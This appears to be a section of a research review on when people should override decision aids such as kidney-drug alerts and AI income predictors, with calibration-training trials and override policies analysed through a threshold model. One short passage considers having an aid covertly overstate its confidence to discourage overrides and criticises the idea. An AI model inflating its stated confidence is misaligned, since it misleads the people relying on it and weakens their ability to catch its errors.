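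*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be risky for patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. Most of the appropriate ones involved patients whose kidney function had dipped briefly or was fluctuating around the drug's cutoff, such as 50 mL per minute for the diabetes drug metformin. A doctor who knows the patient can tell a brief dip from lasting disease, which a fixed cutoff can't do. The two studies covered different alerts, so the difference between 68% and 29% doesn't show that one group of doctors was better.

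When dangers are rare, many overrides are also correct even if the software is good. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and a program flags 18 of them and 49 of the 980 safe ones (5%). The program classifies about 95% of all prescriptions correctly, but only 18 of its 67 alerts are justified. A doctor who ignored every alert would be right in 73% of those cases. The doctor's confidence should be compared here with the accuracy of the alerts rather than the program's overall accuracy, because the doctor sees its advice only when it flags a prescription.

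In the kidney study, the 25 heaviest overriders rejected 95.0% of their alerts and the other prescribers rejected 78.9%. The lighter overriders' decisions were only slightly more often appropriate. This small difference could reflect poor discrimination, but even good discrimination would make little difference when people override nearly everything. If 30% of alerts deserve an override and doctors have a d of 1.5, the threshold model predicts that 32% of overrides will be right at the higher rate and 37% at the lower one. With a d of 0, it predicts 30% at both. A sample of 289 overrides is too small to distinguish these predictions.

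## Trials of remedies for each failure

A remedy for harmful overrides can change how confident people are, how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, or how much control they have over the final answer. To judge a remedy, we need to know its effect on overconfidence, on confidence discrimination, and on the answers people give after seeing an aid's advice. Few trials measure all three. Many are psychology laboratory studies that involve no aid, and many measure only changes in people's confidence ratings.

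### Telling people how accurate they are

Feedback on people's own record quickly reduces their overconfidence. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's (1980) *Training for calibration*, participants made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. In Stone and Opel's (2000) *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, participants received charts and scores showing their calibration and overconfidence on general knowledge questions, and discussed them with the experimenter for 5 to 10 minutes.

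This feedback did not improve discrimination. Stone and Opel also review an experiment by Benson and Önkal in which people forecast the results of football games. Calibration feedback lowered their overconfidence but left their discrimination unchanged, and feedback on their discrimination scores improved nothing. Someone who hears that they were right on only 60% of the answers they gave with 85% confidence can lower their numbers, but can't work out from this which answers were wrong. One experiment in the review found better discrimination after feedback, but Stone and Opel suspect that participants used more levels of the confidence scale, which raises measured discrimination even if people know no more than before.

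Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested a simpler kind of feedback, the word "correct" or "wrong" after each answer. In 330 trials, 443 people judged whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half of them saw the feedback. Meta-d′, which measures how informative their confidence was, averaged 1.23 with feedback and 1.33 without, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second experiment, 60 people did 3,500 trials over seven days, and feedback again failed to improve discrimination. This conflicts with the perception experiment mentioned earlier, in which feedback on a difficult task improved discrimination but not calibration. Task difficulty may explain the conflict, but nobody has shown this.

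Haddara and Rahnev also report that feedback reduced bias, but by bias they don't mean the overconfidence measured elsewhere. The ratings on their four-point scale didn't correspond to particular chances of being right, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was overconfident. Instead, they checked whether people who were better at the task were also more confident. The correlation was 0.27 with feedback and 0.006 without. But a group in which everyone was overconfident by 30 points could still have a perfect correlation. The result shows that feedback helped people judge how they compared with others, but it is weaker evidence about overconfidence than the abstract suggests.

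The benefit didn't carry over to a second task, in which the same people judged, without feedback, whether a grid contained more red or more blue circles. Those who had received feedback on the letters were no less biased in their confidence than those who hadn't. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest transfer to several related tasks and none to two others. A hospital that wants to correct its radiologists' confidence should therefore train them on the kind of scans they will read, rather than give them a general course on overconfidence.

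Bias can also shrink without any feedback. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a study of when people use outside help to save mental effort, participants' underconfidence fell from 14.5 points to 6.3 over the experiment, and it fell significantly even among those who got no feedback. Without an untrained group, researchers could mistake gains from practice alone for effects of the training.

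### Calibrating people before they see advice

None of these experiments included an aid. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three ways to improve people's confidence and then used one of them in decisions with AI advice. The task was to predict a person's income from a profile. In the first of the two experiments, 241 people worked without an aid, either as usual or with one of these methods:

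| Method | What participants did | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Before rating their confidence, named features that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Lower | Higher |
| Bet | Staked 0 to 10 coins on each answer | No clear change | Higher |
| Feedback | Made 20 extra predictions beforehand, with the right answer and a note on their confidence after each, and a calibration chart at the end | Lower | Higher |

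Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, ignoring its sign, and it says little about discrimination.

Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed because the coins were worth too little. Ten coins were worth five cents. The payoff rule may also be at fault. A winning bet earned as much as a losing bet cost, so anyone trying to earn the most should bet the full 10 coins on every answer they think is more likely right than wrong. Participants should make the same bet whether they are 55% or 95% sure, so the game gave them no reason to distinguish between those levels of confidence.

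The gains in accuracy make the results for the other two methods harder to interpret. If an overconfident person answers more questions correctly and their confidence stays the same, their calibration error falls even though they have learned nothing about themselves. Ma and colleagues think the methods made people consider their answers more carefully. The feedback group had also seen 20 more correct answers than the others, which gave them practice at predicting incomes as well as at rating confidence. "Think the opposite" demanded more mental effort than the other methods, and participants tended to like it less.

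The researchers chose feedback for the experiment with advice. They gave 57 people the feedback session and 60 people only a few demonstration cases. Everyone then made a prediction, rated their confidence, saw the aid's prediction and its confidence, and made a final choice. The aid was right 75% of the time.

Harmful overrides, which Ma and colleagues call "under-reliance", became significantly less common with the training. But trained people were no more likely to switch to the aid's answer when they disagreed with it, and their accuracy on disagreements did not clearly improve. Their predictions before seeing advice were better, at 78% accuracy, which was above the aid's. People who are right more often at first have fewer wrong answers to keep. If people accept the aid's answer in 27% of disagreements, as the trained group did, and their errors are independent of the aid's, they would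 make 16 harmful overrides in 100 cases at an initial accuracy of 70%, and 12 at 78%. Harmful overrides would fall by a quarter with no change in how people respond to disagreement.

The training did make people more likely to follow whichever party was more confident, themselves or the aid. This helped when the aid's confidence was a good guide, but made errors significantly more common when the aid was sure and wrong or unsure and right. Acceptance of wrong advice did not fall. Ma and colleagues had reason to hope it would, because in an earlier experiment people with larger calibration errors had both rejected more good advice (correlation 0.40) and accepted more bad advice (0.34). But differences in skill would produce these correlations even if calibration had no effect on decisions.

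Cau and Spano's *Beyond Awareness* (2025) used the same feedback method with less success. In the study, 128 people first made 20 income predictions with feedback and were sorted by the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. With a cutoff of 5, presumably in percentage points, 90.6% were overconfident and 0.8% underconfident. Twenty questions are too few to sort individuals with so small a cutoff. The measured accuracy of someone who is right 75% of the time will typically be off by about 10 points in either direction, so a perfectly calibrated person would get the wrong label roughly half the time. But luck would produce about as many underconfident people as overconfident ones, so most of the group really were overconfident.

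In Cau and Spano's main experiment, 159 people completed the feedback phase, learned their confidence type, and made 20 more predictions. Some had no aid, some saw the aid's advice after answering, and some had an aid adapted to their confidence type. Those without an aid became no more accurate and no better calibrated. Both kinds of aid raised accuracy, and showing the advice after people answered also improved calibration. But Cau and Spano attribute these gains to people copying the aid's answers and confidence without weighing them.

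This does not quite contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared trained people with untrained ones, whereas Cau and Spano trained everyone and compared the feedback phase with the one after it. If people learn most of what feedback can teach them in the first few questions, the baseline would already include much of the improvement. Still, it is discouraging that the aid's answers improved people's accuracy more than anything they had learned about themselves. Similarly, the disclosure screen in the dot experiments lowered overconfidence but did not change people's use of advice.

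These trials did not test a more direct remedy, which is to tell people how confident they should be before overruling the aid. Ma and colleagues showed people their hit rates but gave them no such threshold. They also discuss a tutorial by He and colleagues for people who overestimate their ability, which covered performance on the task as a whole rather than on single cases. Telling a person "your overrides have helped only when you said you were 95% confident" would act on the override threshold itself. The threshold model predicts that this would recover everything lost by someone whose only fault is a misplaced threshold.

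### Teaching people about the task

Confidence can only separate right answers from wrong ones if the person has some information that differs between the two, so the obvious way to improve discrimination is to provide more such information. In a 1977 study that Stone and Opel describe, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people on samples of European and American handwriting, then asked them to tell the two apart. Trained people got 71% right, compared with 51% for untrained people, and their confidence also discriminated better.

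Stone and Opel compared teaching people about a subject with giving them feedback on their performance, using art history for both so that differences between tasks could not explain the result. Feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Teaching improved discrimination but made people more overconfident. They concluded that the two abilities need separate training.

The rise in overconfidence can cancel most of the benefit when people work with an aid. Suppose a course raises a person's d from 0.3 to 1.5 in the threshold model but also adds one unit to all their confidence ratings. They are still right in 30% of disagreements and keep their threshold of 1.315. Their score on disagreements rises only from 68.1% to 70.1%, about the same as always deferring. If they also raised their threshold by one unit, they would score 80.6%. A trial that measured only final decisions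 would show little benefit, even though the course gave them nearly all of what they needed to beat the aid.

### Training introspection

Another approach tries to improve discrimination without new information, by rewarding people for rating their confidence well. The best-known study is *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019). Over eight sessions of 270 trials, 61 people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. One group earned points for confidence that matched their accuracy, and the other for reaching harder levels of the task. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone right about 75% of the time, so that skill could not explain any gain in discrimination. Everyone also took a test without feedback before and after the training.

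The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ rose in the group that earned points for its confidence (p = 0.015), but not in the other group. The first group's score on the points rule also rose, and this gain carried over to an untrained memory task. The evidence that the gain in the ratio carried over to memory was inconclusive.

Participants can earn more points by changing their bias as well as by improving their discrimination. The points rule treats the four ratings as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and awards 1 minus the Brier score. Someone who is right 75% of the time earns an average of 0.64 points per answer by rating every answer 2, and 0.81 by rating every answer 3. Neither habit separates right answers from wrong ones, so a rise in this score, and its transfer to another task, could come from people learning to use higher numbers. Confidence did rise in the rewarded group, as early as the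 first training session.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, argue that the improvement in the ratio has a similar cause. In a two-choice task, a person who is guessing is right half the time, so "very low confidence" would normally mean a 50% chance of being right. Under the points rule, it meant certainty of being wrong. People who understood the rule therefore had little reason to use the bottom half of the scale. Their best strategy was to answer 3 when the chance of being right was between 50% and 83%, and 4 when it was higher. Rouy and colleagues suggest that two levels are easier to apply consistently than four, which could raise the ratio even if introspection is no better. The researchers had also introduced the rewards at the same time, since participants earned nothing for their ratings in the test before training.

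The timing in the original data fits this account. Rouy and colleagues found that the rewarded group pulled ahead between the first test and the first training session, but its ratio did not improve more than the other group's from then until the final test. Average confidence jumped between the last five trials of the first test and the first five trials of training. A skill that people build through practice should not appear this suddenly.

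Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They simulated people who merely raised their confidence and found that the ratio should fall, but the observed ratio rose. The simulation doesn't address the objection that two ratings are easier to apply than four, because that depends on the amount of noise at each step of the scale.

Rouy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and a scale that ran from 50% to 100%. They found moderate evidence that the training did not improve the ratio. They had planned to stop once the evidence was strong enough in either direction, and did so after 18 people. Because the sample was small and they reused the original study's control group instead of recruiting a new one, the replication doesn't rule out a small gain from training. But the original trial is no longer good evidence for one.

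Even a perfect training method could improve confidence discrimination only up to a limit, because introspection can only recover information the person had when answering. In Haddara and Rahnev's letter task, d′ averaged about 1.8 and meta-d′ about 1.3. Under the standard model, these values correspond to a type 2 AUC of 0.71, which perfect introspection would raise to 0.77. Neither of these training trials tested whether people became better at deciding when to take advice.

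### Information that the aid doesn't have

New information helps most when the aid lacks it. Suppose a radiologist and an aid disagree on 100 scans, and the radiologist is right on 30 of them but no more confident in those 30 than in the other 70. The radiologist should always defer, and would score 70. Suppose also that in 20 of the 100 cases the patient's notes, which the aid hasn't seen, mention something relevant, such as an old scar that looks like a tumour. The radiologist is right in 16 of those 20 cases and in 14 of the other 80. After reading the notes, the radiologist can overrule the aid in the 20 cases and defer in the rest, scoring 16 + 66 = 82. The type 2 AUC on the disagreements rises from 0.5 to 0.74.

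Giving the radiologist a sharper copy of the same image would help less if the aid already uses the detail that the sharper copy reveals. The radiologist would get more scans right, but mostly ones that the aid also gets right, so these cases would change from disagreements to agreements. The radiologist's overall accuracy and type 2 AUC might both rise, even though they would have no better reason than before to overrule the aid.

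Field evidence partly supports access to private information as a remedy. The patient's history, which the aid could not read, helped the radiologists in the X-ray experiment, and doctors who rightly overrode kidney alerts often knew that a low reading was temporary. But the bail judges' extra information helped a minority of them and misled the rest, so this remedy works only for people who know which parts of the information matter.

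Explanations of the aid's reasoning can also inform people about a task. *Knowing (not) to know* describes two experiments in which experts made predictions for money and could hand each one to an AI system. Some experts, chosen at random, first saw explanations of how the system made its predictions. The explanations brought their confidence closer to their performance and partly improved their confidence discrimination. These experts also handed over more predictions and chose better which ones to hand over.

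This happened only when the explanations showed that the system's logic differed from the person's own, and the main result was a general loss of confidence. The researchers warn that people may lose confidence even where they perform well. This loss is a change in bias, and an overconfident person who loses confidence will delegate more and do better without discriminating any better. To isolate the effect on discrimination, an experimenter would need a comparison group that delegates just as many predictions without having seen an explanation. Delegation also differs from overriding, because people delegate before they know what the aid will answer. Someone who has already seen and disagreed with the aid's answer may react to an explanation differently. Ma and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

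### Limiting the right to override

An organisation can reduce how much depends on people's confidence instead of trying to improve their confidence judgments. The mildest way is to cap the number of overrides. Limited to 40 overrides in 1,000 cases, Readers C and D from the discussion of chest X-rays would each get about 15 more answers right than by always deferring. Reader E would get about 18 fewer, compared with 90 fewer without a cap. A cap still relies on people sensing when the aid is wrong and saving their overrides for those cases instead of using them up early.

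A stricter policy lets people override only if their record supports it. A record helps predict later performance, as it did for the bail judges, but short records are unreliable. Someone whose overrides are right 45% of the time in the long run does harm on a two-choice task, but has about a one in five chance of being right in more than half of 50 overrides. Someone whose overrides are right 55% of the time has more than a one in four chance of failing the same test. With 400 overrides, the chance of wrongly approving the first person falls to 2%. The person with a d of 1.5 in the threshold model overrides in about one in 10 cases, so they would need nearly 4,000 cases to build a record that long.

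The policy also cuts off its own evidence, because people who may not override make no new overrides to assess. An organisation can avoid this by asking everyone, including people whose answers don't count, to record an answer before they see the aid's. This also produces the data needed for a threshold sweep.

A system can instead decide case by case when the person has the last word. The colour experiment by Li and Steyvers gives a rough idea of how much this could add. A computer could apply their formula for an ideal person with no useful self-confidence, using the aid's answer when the aid's confidence is above the switch-point and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have scored 2 to 4 points more than the participants did with the three 66% accurate aids whose confidence was informative, but it would have added nothing with the 55% accurate aid.

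People may resist such a system. In earlier work, Ma and colleagues built an interface that estimated, for each case, whether the person or the aid was more likely to be right, and changed how it presented the advice to match. They report that some users doubted the estimates, which made the method less effective. They also worry that nudging people this way reduces their autonomy, which is one reason they turned to calibrating the person instead.

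Having the aid overstate its confidence is a more covert way to reduce overrides. People in the dot experiments gave more weight to an adviser with higher mean confidence, but their accuracy barely changed. Exaggeration would also make the aid's wrong answers more persuasive, and people who discovered it would have good reason to ignore the aid's confidence altogether.

If people cannot override the aid, the final decisions are exactly as accurate as the aid. The danger is that the aid may meet cases unlike those it was trained on. Suppose an aid is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones, a person is right on 60% of both, and their errors are independent. The table shows the number of right answers per 1,000 cases as unusual cases become more common.

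| | 50 unusual cases | 300 unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| The aid decides everything | 875 | 750 |
| The person decides the unusual cases | 885 | 810 |
| Share of all disagreements that the person wins | 18% | 33% |

Forbidding overrides loses 10 right answers per 1,000 when unusual cases are rare, and 60 once they become common. A rule based on the person's overall record would still forbid overrides, because the person still loses two thirds of their disagreements with the aid. The person wins 69% of the disagreements on unusual cases, but this shows only if someone has sorted the cases by type. Overrides are also an early sign that an aid has stopped working well. Without them, an organisation has to check samples of the aid's answers or wait for the consequences of its mistakes.

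### When the remedy doesn't fit the fault

The threshold model can show what happens when people get a remedy for a fault they don't have. Two hypothetical people are each right in 30% of their disagreements with the aid, overrule it when their confidence passes 1.315, and rate their confidence one unit too high every time. One has a d of 1.5, so their confidence discriminates well, and the other has a d of 0, so theirs doesn't discriminate at all. The table gives their accuracy on disagreements.

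| Remedy | Person with d = 1.5 | Person with d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 54.9% |
| Remove the average overconfidence | 80.6% | 66.2% |
| Match confidence to accuracy at every level | 80.6% | 70.0% |
| Raise d to 1.5 and leave the overconfidence | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Raise d to 1.5 and remove the overconfidence | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Forbid overrides | 70.0% | 70.0% |

For the person with a d of 0, removing the average overconfidence helps a great deal but leaves them worse off than always deferring. They still feel sure enough to overrule the aid in about 9 of every 100 disagreements, and they are wrong in 70% of those. With full calibration, they learn that they are equally accurate at every level of confidence and always less accurate than the aid, so they stop overriding. They then score 70.0% on disagreements and 77.8% over all cases, exactly matching the aid. Reader B stopped at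 the aid's score for the same reason. More calibration training can't raise either of them above that score, because their confidence doesn't help them identify which of the aid's answers to reject.

In a trial on people like this, calibration would raise accuracy on disagreements by 15 points and cut harmful overrides from 26 per 100 disagreements to none. Telling people to accept every answer from the aid would have the same effect, so such trials need a comparison with always deferring. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, trained people's final accuracy was higher than the aid's, but it was already higher before they saw any advice.

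The opposite mistake is harder to notice. The person with a d of 1.5 scores 70.1% without any remedy, so if a manager forbade them to override, their results would barely change and the manager might conclude that their judgment was no better than the aid's. With a higher threshold, they would have scored 10.6 points more than the aid on those disagreements.
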